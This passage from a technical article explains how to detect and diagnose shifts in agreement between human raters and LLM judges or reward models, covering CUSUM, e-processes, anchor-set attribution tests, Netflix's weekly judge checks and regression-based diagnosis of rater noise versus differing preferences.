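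3. Compare the running sum with its lowest value so far.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold and enough measurements have arrived.

If the normal disagreement rate is estimated by averaging all the data so far, comparisons from the new raters shift that average and make the change look smaller. After 1,000 comparisons with 25% disagreement and 1,000 with 30%, the average is 27.5%, so the new raters' disagreement rate appears to be 2.5 percentage points above normal instead of 5.

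Lowering the threshold catches more real changes but also gives more false alarms, and software defaults are a poor guide to setting it. Menelaus defaults to a slack of 0.01 and a threshold of 20, while CapyMOA, another open-source library, defaults to 0.005 and 50. If a team codes each disagreement as 1 and each agreement as 0, a rise in the disagreement rate from 25% to 30% would typically take at least 500 comparisons to trigger an alarm with Menelaus's defaults and at least 1,100 with CapyMOA's. A team has to choose its own threshold, usually by running the test on past data in which nothing changed.

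### E-processes

An e-process doesn't need this calibration. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains it as a betting game. The analyst starts with a capital of 1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. Each result multiplies the capital, and a large capital is evidence of a change.

In the LLM judge example, the analyst can multiply the capital by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 after each disagreement and by 0.70/0.75 = 0.933 after each agreement. If the disagreement rate is still 25%, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.933 = 1, so the game is fair.

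Nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to quit. Suppose the analyst quits as soon as the capital reaches 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time when nothing had changed, the average capital on quitting would exceed 5% × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This is Ville's inequality:

P(capital ever reaches 1/α, if nothing has changed) ≤ α

With a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often the team checks or when it stops.

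If every observation multiplied the capital by 1.05, it would cross 20 at step 62, since 1.05⁶¹ is 19.6 and 1.05⁶² is 20.6. In practice, though, the capital goes up and down. If disagreement rises to 30%, the logarithm of the capital in the example grows by an average of 0.0064 per comparison, so it takes about 470 comparisons on average to reach ln(20) = 3.0. The wait varies because of noise, and in about four runs out of five it is between 150 and 950 comparisons.

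The time needed to detect a change also depends on the bet. With these multipliers, detecting a rise to 40% would take about 95 comparisons, but the capital would tend to shrink after a rise to only 27%. Analysts can adjust the bet as results come in, and the guarantee still holds if they set each bet before seeing the result it applies to.

The threshold is somewhat stricter than necessary for a team that will stop on a fixed date. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives the exact relation for a finite period and identifies three reasons why the false-alarm rate stays below the limit. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that some slack arises because capital often jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

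### When the change comes late

An e-process can be slow to detect a change if it has already run for a long time. In the example, the capital tends to shrink before the change and is typically around 0.002 after 1,000 comparisons. If disagreement then rises to 30%, the capital has to recover first, so detection takes about 1,430 comparisons on average instead of 470.

Shin and colleagues' solution is to start a new e-process at every step and combine them. In the simplest version, the analyst tops the capital up to 1 whenever it has fallen below that:

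new capital = multiplier × max(old capital, 1)

This is CUSUM again, with multiplication in place of addition. The threshold now limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 comparisons before a false alarm, which is too few to be useful. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000, but detecting the rise to 30% then takes up to about 1,400 comparisons on average, no matter when the rise happens.

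Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They assumed only that no game's points difference exceeded 80, and set the threshold to allow at most one false alarm every 1,000 games on average. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after star player LeBron James returned. Assuming only a limit on the values is useful for ratings, which are bounded but rarely follow a standard distribution.

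The method requires a description of normal behaviour. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes an alternative for when the analyst doesn't know the average before the change either. If a lab knows the date a new vendor starts, it can avoid the problem of late changes by starting a new e-process that day.

### Hosted models that change without notice

A team that uses a judge hosted by another company has to watch for changes in the judge as well as in the raters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for over four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers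 compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour windows and counted only very large jumps as changes.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the hosted models, or nearly one a year for each model. None was at OpenAI, and 34 were in models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

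Only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore introduces a test that needs only the model's text. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in its weights breaks the tie. Over 23 days, the test detected changes in 8 of 53 hosted models. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which a provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per model.

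These tests need few resources and are sensitive, but they detect any change in the model, including ones that don't affect its grades. They can't detect a change of raters. They are best used to decide when to check the judge against human labels.

### Li's test of who changed

When an LLM judge's average score for a product falls, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li tried to tell these apart by running one set of e-processes on the product's scores alongside another on the anchor set.

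The study used two human-rated datasets of 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses rated on five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, and TL;DR contains summaries rated on four. A cheap model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) scored every item, and the main judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored a random 30% of them to correct the cheap model's errors.

The product monitor used a separate e-process for each combination of topic and criterion, and tested for a fall of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li pooled the topics instead, the monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, even when the judge scored 30% of items.

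For the anchors, Li rescaled the difference between the judge's score and the human label to run from 0 to 1:

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

Before monitoring started, Li calculated the judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. Each later check multiplies the capital by

1 + λ × (gap − average gap)

where λ is the size of a bet that the judge has become more lenient. Suppose the average gap is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and the judge gives 0.75 to an answer that people rated 0.5. The gap is 0.625, and the capital grows by 10%. A second e-process, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become stricter.

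Monitoring five criteria in two directions on HelpSteer2 required ten anchor e-processes. To keep the overall chance of a false anchor alarm at or below 10%, Li raised each threshold from 10 to 100.

The rule for assigning blame depends on the order of the alarms:

| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm | No change |
| Anchor alarm, with no product alarm or one that came later | Judge |
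| Anchor alarm soon after the product alarm, within a set number of items (the guard window) | Judge |
| Product alarm, with no anchor alarm inside the guard window | Product |

If both have changed, the verdict is still "judge", because a product alarm based on a changed judge can't be trusted.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and ran each condition 60 times. The judge changes were the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash described earlier and a prompt that told the original judge to be stricter. The main configuration had 200 anchors, and the judge rescored one after every five ordinary items. Li compared the e-processes with a rolling z-test and Page-Hinkley on the same anchor scores. The z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. The Page-Hinkley threshold was calibrated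 on 60 separate streams with no change. Each cell gives the HelpSteer2 result first and the TL;DR result second.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Caught the new version | Caught the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-processes | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The e-processes caught the new version in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs. The table shows 97%, apparently because it leaves out two runs in which the alarm came before the change. The z-test raised an alarm in every run with a changed judge, but the alarm came too early in 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs. Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms, but on HelpSteer2 it was no more likely to raise an alarm for the new version than when nothing changed.

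### The race between the two alarms

The switch to a new version was an easy test of attribution because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor detects only falling scores, so the switch could not have triggered it. A stricter judge lowers the product's scores, and the anchor alarm then has to come before the product alarm, or soon after it, for the drop to be attributed to the judge. Li calls this the attribution race.

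Too few anchor checks can lose the race. Li lowered all the judge's scores by 0.25, with some added noise, and used a guard window of 50 items:

| Anchors | Typical delay of the anchor alarm (HelpSteer2, TL;DR) | Judge changes blamed on the product (HelpSteer2, TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| 200, one check per 5 items | 120, 140 items | 0 of 60, 5 of 60 |
| 50, one check per 20 items | 420, 440 items | 48 of 60, 58 of 60 |

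With the smaller set, the monitor detected a problem but misidentified the cause, and a team that trusted it would have rolled back a healthy product. Li changed the number of anchors and the frequency of checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the alarm took a similar number of checks either way, 21 when checking every 20 items (420 items) and 24 when checking every 5 (120 items), which suggests that frequency mattered most here.

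A wider guard window also reduces wrong verdicts. With the stricter prompt, Li ran 60 simulations in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the product changed too. Widening the window from 50 items to 300 reduced the number of wrong verdicts on HelpSteer2 from 29 out of 120 to 10. On TL;DR, where the prompt had a larger effect, the number fell from 5 to 0. The wider window did not reduce detection of real product declines, but a team might have to wait another 300 items before blaming the product.

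Improving the product monitor can make the verdicts less accurate. On HelpSteer2, with the stricter prompt, the share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the product rose from 3% with the weakest product monitor to 33% with the strongest, because the stronger monitor reacted faster to the judge's lower scores. A team that has its judge score more ordinary items should therefore also have it check anchors more often.

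The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item. It caught declines in the product in 56 of 60 runs on TL;DR and 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2, where it caught changes in the judge more reliably. The 60 runs reshuffle the same stored scores, so the study covers only two real judge changes. The anchor e-processes also pool all topics, so a judge change limited to coding questions would be harder to catch.

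### Using the same method on raters

A team can also use the proxy to monitor the raters. It keeps a fixed set of items with the proxy's stored scores and mixes a few of them into the current raters' ordinary work each day. The items and scores can't change, so a lasting rise in disagreement between the raters and the stored scores suggests a change in the raters, their instructions or the interface. This is a bridging sample that the team collects continuously. Li did not test this method, and no published study has used an e-process to detect a change of raters.

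People are harder to monitor this way than a judge. Li's baseline was exact because the original judge had already scored every anchor, but a baseline from human ratings is an estimate. For example, a disagreement rate of 25% measured on 200 independent comparisons has a standard error of 3 points. If the old raters' true rate is 28%, the capital in the earlier example will eventually grow past any threshold, even though the raters haven't changed. The team can collect more baseline ratings, or bet only against a rate safely above the estimate, such as 30%, and accept that it will miss smaller changes.

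The guarantee also fails if earlier ratings help to predict the next one when nothing has changed. Suppose a strict rater disagrees with the proxy 40% of the time and does 25 comparisons in a row. The capital would typically more than double because of one person. It is safer to treat each rater's whole batch as one observation:

multiplier = 1 + λ × (rater's disagreement rate − 25%)

With λ at 3, the strict rater multiplies the capital by 1.45, and a rater who disagrees 20% of the time multiplies it by 0.85. The monitor is then slower, because its speed depends on the number of new raters rather than the number of comparisons they do.

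The team may want a separate e-process for each topic, because opposite changes on different topics can cancel out. With 20 topics, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 20 to 400. This doubles the average number of comparisons needed on a given topic to detect a change there, since ln(400) is twice ln(20).

### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix uses a simpler method that compares the judge with current raters every week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges that check short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. The judges pass or reject each explanation on three criteria. The system sends rejected explanations back for rewriting and drops any that still fail after three retries.

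Each week, the team draws about 300 explanations, with fixed shares for those that passed at once, passed after rewriting or never passed, and with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people label each explanation, and the majority label counts as correct. The team then scores the judge and every rater against the majority label on three measures: the share of bad explanations they reject, the share of good ones they pass, and how often they reject a bad one for the right reason. An alert goes off if, on any measure,

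judge's score < raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

In a week with many borderline explanations, raters disagree more and the rule's passing threshold falls, so the judge doesn't fail just because the items were hard. The team applies the rule separately to newly added titles, since problems should appear there first.

No alert went off during a five-week trial of the explanations with tens of millions of Netflix members. That is reassuring about the judge, but the trial therefore didn't test whether the rule catches a real decline. The retraining that should follow an alert has not run on the live system either.

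After a change of raters, the allowance for difficulty becomes a weakness. Suppose three old raters score 0.93, 0.90 and 0.87 on one measure, and three new ones score 0.93, 0.86 and 0.79:

| | Raters' mean | Standard deviation | Bar | Judge at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old raters | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.84 | Fails |
| New raters | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.72 | Passes |

The judge has not improved, but it now passes because the new raters are less consistent. The wider spread accounts for two thirds of the fall in the bar, and the lower mean accounts for one third. To prevent this, a team could keep the old bar as a minimum until it understands why the raters disagree more. It could also plot the raters' mean and standard deviation separately and check the raters if either changes suddenly.

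The rule can also give false alarms, because a standard deviation based on three people is very imprecise. If the judge were simply a fourth rater from the same pool, it would fall below the bar about 11% of the time on each measure, assuming raters' scores are normally distributed. With ten raters, the figure is about 4%. The raters also have an advantage over the judge because each of them helps decide the majority label. A team that repeats the check every week on several measures therefore runs into the problem of repeated testing again.

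The weekly review also found problems that were not reflected in the scores. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but very different cultural settings. Others met every criterion but still read oddly. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow. This keeps the raters and judges consistent with each other, but their agreement can stay high while the standard changes, so the team needs to record the date of each revision.

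### Retuning the judge automatically

Some teams may want monitoring to trigger a correction without waiting for a person. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko et al., 2026) tested a system that rewrites a judge's prompt as human scores arrive. The judges rated e-commerce chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the study measured the average distance between the judges' scores and the human scores. In one experiment, the mix of conversations changed abruptly after item 214 of 500, for example from mostly low-scoring to mostly high-scoring. The judge model and the human scores stayed the same.

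The researchers compared 12 combinations of judge model and rewriting method on a fixed schedule of six updates. In every combination, the advantage over the original prompt shrank just after the shift. By the end, all 12 again beat the original prompt, though most by a smaller margin than before the shift.

Tuning a judge too closely to recent data can make it less accurate when the data changes. One method asks a language model to write new scoring rubrics and keeps the best. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and low-scoring conversations first, this method's typical error was 58% lower than the original prompt's before the shift, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower at the end. A judge tuned closely to one vendor's raters might also do worse than a judge with a generic prompt when a new vendor takes over, but the study did not test this.

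The researchers also tried updating the prompt whenever the average error over recent items passed a limit. With a window of 20 items and a limit of 0.4, the rubric method's overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. With a window of 50 and a limit of 0.6, it was 0.56, slightly worse than the schedule. But the 0.4 limit was below the judge's usual error, so it probably triggered an update almost every time the window filled, rather than only when the error rose. Much of the benefit may have come from updating more often.

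Kleinkop and colleagues used one benchmark and three repeats per condition, and every human score arrived immediately. Real feedback is slower, sparser and noisier. A change of raters would also raise the measured error and trigger an update that fits the judge to the new raters, whether or not they represent the target. Netflix's design is safer here because a person has to approve each new rubric before the judge uses it, and the team keeps the previous version so it can revert.

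## Finding out what changed after an alarm

An alarm shows that the proxy and the raters now agree less, but not why. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, and some of the more laborious ones can't be interpreted until those are done.

| Suspect | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The proxy's version | Score stored items again | The new scores differ from the stored ones |
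| 2. Instructions and interface | Randomly give half of the current raters the old version | Agreement recovers in that half only |
| 3. Items | Have the current raters judge old items | Agreement is normal on old items and low on new ones |
| 4. Rater mix | Reweight the ratings to the old mix of groups | Agreement recovers |
| 5. Rater noise | Regress choices on the preference margin, and repeat some items | The slope is flatter, and raters often contradict themselves |
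| 6. Preferences within groups | Add features such as length to the regression, group by group | A feature has a clear effect, and raters repeat their choices |

Several causes can operate at once, so finding one doesn't rule out others. If restoring the old instructions recovers 2 points of a 6-point fall, the other 4 still need an explanation.

In the first check, the team should run the stored items through the whole scoring process, not just the model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the rules for combining and normalising scores as parts of the reward function, and recommends versioning them with the model. Raising a judge's pass mark from 7 to 8, for example, would change its agreement with raters even if the model stayed the same.

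Small edits to a judge's prompt can also change its ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. GPT-OSS 120B was the most affected. Its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, which would reduce a 50% chance to 35%.

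People's answers also depend on how a team asks. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives examples in which people who scored two responses separately favoured one, while people who compared them favoured the other. Those who compared wrote about the differences, such as one response being "a bit unnatural", while those who scored mostly explained what was good about each. A team that switches from scores to comparisons when it changes vendors could mistake this effect for a difference between the raters.

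### When the content has changed

A reward model can lose accuracy on new content even when the raters stay the same. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on summaries that people had compared in English. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and compared the model's choices with the original human ones.

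| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of choices it gets right. Unfamiliar responses worsened both measures more than unfamiliar prompts did. Some of the loss may come from the translation software, which could have made good summaries worse, and newer models trained on many languages would probably do better. But the fall of almost 8 points is larger than the 5-point fall in the earlier example, and it happened without any change of raters.

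The rise in calibration error complicates the later checks. Suppose a reward model gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance on new content, a margin of 1.39, but raters choose that response only 65% of the time. Regressing their choices on the margin gives a slope of 0.45, about the same as if the model were right and the raters had become much noisier. The team should therefore run the regression first on old items, where the model's calibration is known.

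*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes "prompt shift", in which the prompts change, from "response shift", in which a different model answers the same prompts. A lab can separate the two by having its newest model answer old prompts. If agreement falls as much on the resulting response pairs as on entirely new ones, the new responses caused the drop. A retained panel of old raters should also judge the pairs from old prompts.

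LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar content without any human labels, using a number calculated from the two scores:

energy score = −ln(e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

This number tends to be higher when the content is unlike the training data. In comparisons between an ordinary pair and a pair with translated responses, it was higher for the translated pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too weak for judging single items, but the average over a large batch should be more informative. A high number can only show that the content is unfamiliar, and the proxy may still be scoring it correctly.

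Moving between preference datasets changes more things at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3 correctly predicted 79.3% of choices in that dataset but only 61.0% in another, Anthropic Helpful. Part of this 18-point drop occurred because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. The same model trained directly on Anthropic Helpful reached 72.6%, so the mismatch between the datasets accounts for about 12 points. The average loss measured this way across all pairs of datasets was 5.2 points.

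We can't tell how many of those 12 points come from the raters and how many from the content. The average preferred response is 389 tokens long in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the prompts differ too. HelpSteer3's raters also graded how much better one response was, while Anthropic's only chose the better one. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes.

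Adding new responses to the training comparisons can reverse a reward model's ranking of two old ones. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, which is based on how often raters prefer each response to the others. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 55% of the vote. But A's average share against the other two is 55%, while B's is 72.5% because everyone prefers B to C. A reward model trained only on A and B will favour A, while one trained equally on all three pairs will favour B. A lab that retrains after its model starts producing responses like C could see this reversal and wrongly attribute it to a change in the raters.

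A reward model or judge doesn't always fail when the content it scores changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Across 25,600 answers per run, the average reward the judge gave never exceeded the fifth model's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat. But the paper measured accuracy against an answer key, so this is weak evidence about judging tone or helpfulness.

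A fixed test set may not contain the kind of item on which the proxy now fails. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for those on which two reward models disagree most, and get verdicts only on those. This is a good way to find out what kind of item the proxy fails on, but it can't estimate how often the proxy fails, because the prompts are chosen for disagreement.

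### Noisier raters or different preferences

Suppose the current raters disagree with the proxy about old items too, and reweighting the groups doesn't close the gap. The raters may be less careful than the old ones, or they may want something different. The regression used earlier for the Chow test can help to distinguish these if it includes a feature of the responses, such as length:

P(rater picks A) = sigmoid(b × preference margin + c × length difference)

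The length difference is A's length minus B's, in units of, say, 100 words. If the reward model fits the old raters well, b is about 1 for them and c is about 0, since the scores already reflect how much they like length. The table shows how often raters choose the response that the reward model favours:

| Pair | Old raters (b = 1, c = 0) | Noisier raters (b = 0.5, c = 0) | Raters who dislike length (b = 1, c = −0.8) |
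|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 1, equal length | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| Margin 0.5, equal length | 62% | 56% | 62% |
| Margin 0.5, favoured response one unit longer | 62% | 56% | 43% |
| Margin 0.5, favoured response one unit shorter | 62% | 56% | 79% |

The noisier raters agree less with the reward model on every pair, but most of them still prefer the response with the higher score. On the third pair, most of the raters who dislike length prefer the shorter response, so a reward model that still scores the longer one higher mispredicts their preference.

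The reversal barely shows in overall agreement. If, among pairs with a margin of 0.5, the favoured response is longer in half and shorter in the other half, overall agreement falls only from 62% to 61%. A regression without the length term would give a slope of about 0.86, which the team might mistake for slight carelessness by the new raters.

Detecting an effect this large doesn't take much data. With 500 independent comparisons and length differences that typically vary by about one unit, the standard error of c is roughly 0.1. The design effect of 2.2 from earlier examples raises it to 0.15, still far smaller than 0.8. The coefficient c is the new raters' weight on length minus the reward model's, so if the model adds 0.3 to a score for each extra unit of length, a c of −0.8 means the new raters' weight is −0.5.

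A flatter slope might mean that raters all care less about what the model rewards, or that some are clicking at random. At a margin of 1, agreement would be 62% whether the slope halved or 47% of votes were random. Easier pairs help distinguish the two causes. At a margin of 3, where the old raters agree with the model 95% of the time, agreement would be 82% if the slope halved and 74% with the same share of random votes. This is another reason to include obvious choices in a bridging sample.

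Length is only one feature that could explain the change, and a team may not guess the one that matters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) find candidate features automatically. They train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two responses in each pair. This small network describes each pair using a few of 32 learned features. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a logistic regression estimates its effect on raters' choices, controlling for length. With about four active features per pair, their predictions achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

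The same feature often had opposite effects in different datasets. Jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and less likely in PRISM. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points on Chatbot Arena, whereas raters of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Those datasets differ in content as well as raters, but a lab could run the same analysis on a bridging sample, where the content is fixed.

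The coefficients still need interpretation. In the Community Alignment data, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. Also, 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A team that concluded from such a coefficient that a new vendor's raters were anti-environmental would probably be wrong.

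The regression also can't detect a preference about a feature that doesn't differ between the paired responses. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that one response had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of pairs from Arena-style data but only 20% of pairs in PRISM. If a vendor's first batch contains few pairs that differ in formatting, its raters will seem to have no preference about it.

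### Why opposed groups can look like noise

Suppose half of the new raters like long responses and half dislike them, with length weights of +1.9 and −1.9. If a pair has a margin of 1 and the favoured response is one unit longer, 95% of the first group and 29% of the second choose it, an average of 62%. The average is the same if the favoured response is one unit shorter. The regression would show no overall effect of length and a flatter slope, which is also the result if all the raters are noisy.

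Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases. If a person chooses A with probability p each time, they give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| | Everyone is noisy | Two opposed halves |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who choose the favoured response | 62% | 62% |
| Two different raters agree | 53% | 53% |
| One rater gives the same answer twice | 53% | 75% |

Disagreement between raters is noise if they agree with themselves no more often than with one another. If they agree with themselves much more often, they have different preferences, and a single reward model will fit neither half of the raters well. This comparison assumes that raters don't remember their first answers, because remembering would make them look more consistent than they are.

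Movva and colleagues found opposed preferences of this kind in Community Alignment when they let the effect of each feature vary from rater to rater. Raters as a whole strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This method needs only rater identifiers and enough comparisons per person, not repeated items. However, it can find only disagreements about features in the model, while repeated items can reveal disagreements about things nobody thought to include as features.

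Few preference datasets include repeated annotations by the same rater. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) suggests that people are probably consistent at most 90% of the time, but notes that this is hard to measure without such repeats. In P-SOUPS, one of the datasets the paper examined, a majority vote matched individual users' choices only 51% to 59% of the time. The paper attributes this to "preference conflicts or noise", and repeated annotations would distinguish the two.

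A small test gives some idea of how consistently raters normally repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few people that difference could be chance. A 68% repeat rate would result if each choice matched the person's usual preference 80% of the time. In that case, even a proxy that predicted those usual preferences perfectly would agree with only 80% of the choices.

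Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats of earlier ones, shown at least 20 items later and in a different session where possible. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one person's consistency, which seems optimistic, because with 20 repeats a consistency rate of 75% has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Fifty raters with 20 repeats each would give a good estimate of the pool's consistency, but 20 repeats are too few to safely justify dismissing an individual rater.

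### Raters who read the question differently

Raters can be consistent and still interpret a question differently from how the team intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Having the same people rate the same items again won't reveal this, because each person applies the same interpretation every time.

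Psychologists call the property that fails here measurement invariance, which holds when a question measures the same thing in different groups. A common way to test it is to model each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × underlying quality + noise

and check whether the intercepts, loadings and noise are the same for both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also describes a weaker form, metric invariance, in which only the loadings have to match. That is enough for many pairwise comparisons, in which a difference in intercepts (one pool being harsher) cancels out but a difference in loadings does not.

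Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance in a particular question. To test for it, an analyst matches cases on everything else the raters reported and checks whether the two groups still answer the question differently. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their father has dementia. Response A lists options for care, and response B offers comfort. Old raters call A more helpful 70% of the time, and new raters do so 40% of the time. But 90% of each pool say that A is more informative, and 90% say that B is more comforting. The pools see the same qualities in the responses and differ only in which response they call "helpful".

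That result alone doesn't show whether the new raters define the word differently or value comfort more. The team could randomly assign some raters from each pool to answer "Which response would you rather receive?" instead. If 65% of both pools then choose A, the original wording caused the gap and the team should rewrite the question. If the gap remains, it probably reflects a difference in preferences. Interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their answers, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, could also reveal a misreading nobody anticipated.

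Sachdeva and Boudol show how a statistical model can find such questions. They used a hate-speech dataset in which 11,143 people had answered the ten questions about 50,070 comments. In their Rasch model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over the next less hateful one are

comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that answer

A severe rater needs more evidence before calling something hateful. The researchers fixed the first two terms at values estimated from human ratings, then added a term for each combination of language model and question. If that term is far from zero, the language model treats the question differently than its general severity would predict.

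All nine language models were more likely than the typical person to choose answers that rated a comment as hateful, but 30 of the 90 added terms were also significant. The models were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech", and generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do and the overall label more broadly. Correcting for the models' general severity would not remove these differences.

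On the question about violence, the models also used the five answer options in a disordered way, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more hateful comment. Measuring agreement between the models did not reveal this fault. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.76 for that question. The same method could compare two vendors' human raters, provided they answer several questions about each response.

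### Does filtering remove noise or people?

If the checks suggest that raters are noisy, dropping the least consistent ones can change the combined ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points.

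The appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13-point gap is between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To test the verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with using everyone, 17 prompts flipped when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The two counts add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters accounts for only 17 of those flips, or about 11% of prompts.

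That would still be a substantial effect. The consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful, so dropping the others makes the verdicts stricter. Random errors around a shared opinion would not normally shift verdicts in one direction.

It is doubtful, however, that the measure of inconsistency detects noise. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings. Consider two imaginary raters who would give exactly the same answers if asked again:

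| | Ratings of 100 overall (the rest are 0) | Ratings of 100 among five self-harm prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 50% | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Permissive rater | 10% | 2 of 5 | 3.3 |

The permissive rater looks four times as inconsistent only because they save high ratings for the worst requests. Filtering on this ratio could therefore remove people with a higher threshold for harm, which would also explain why the remaining raters are stricter.

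The paper has better evidence of real noise elsewhere. One PRISM participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Three pairs are too few to estimate how common this is, but no plausible difference in values explains the reactor ratings.

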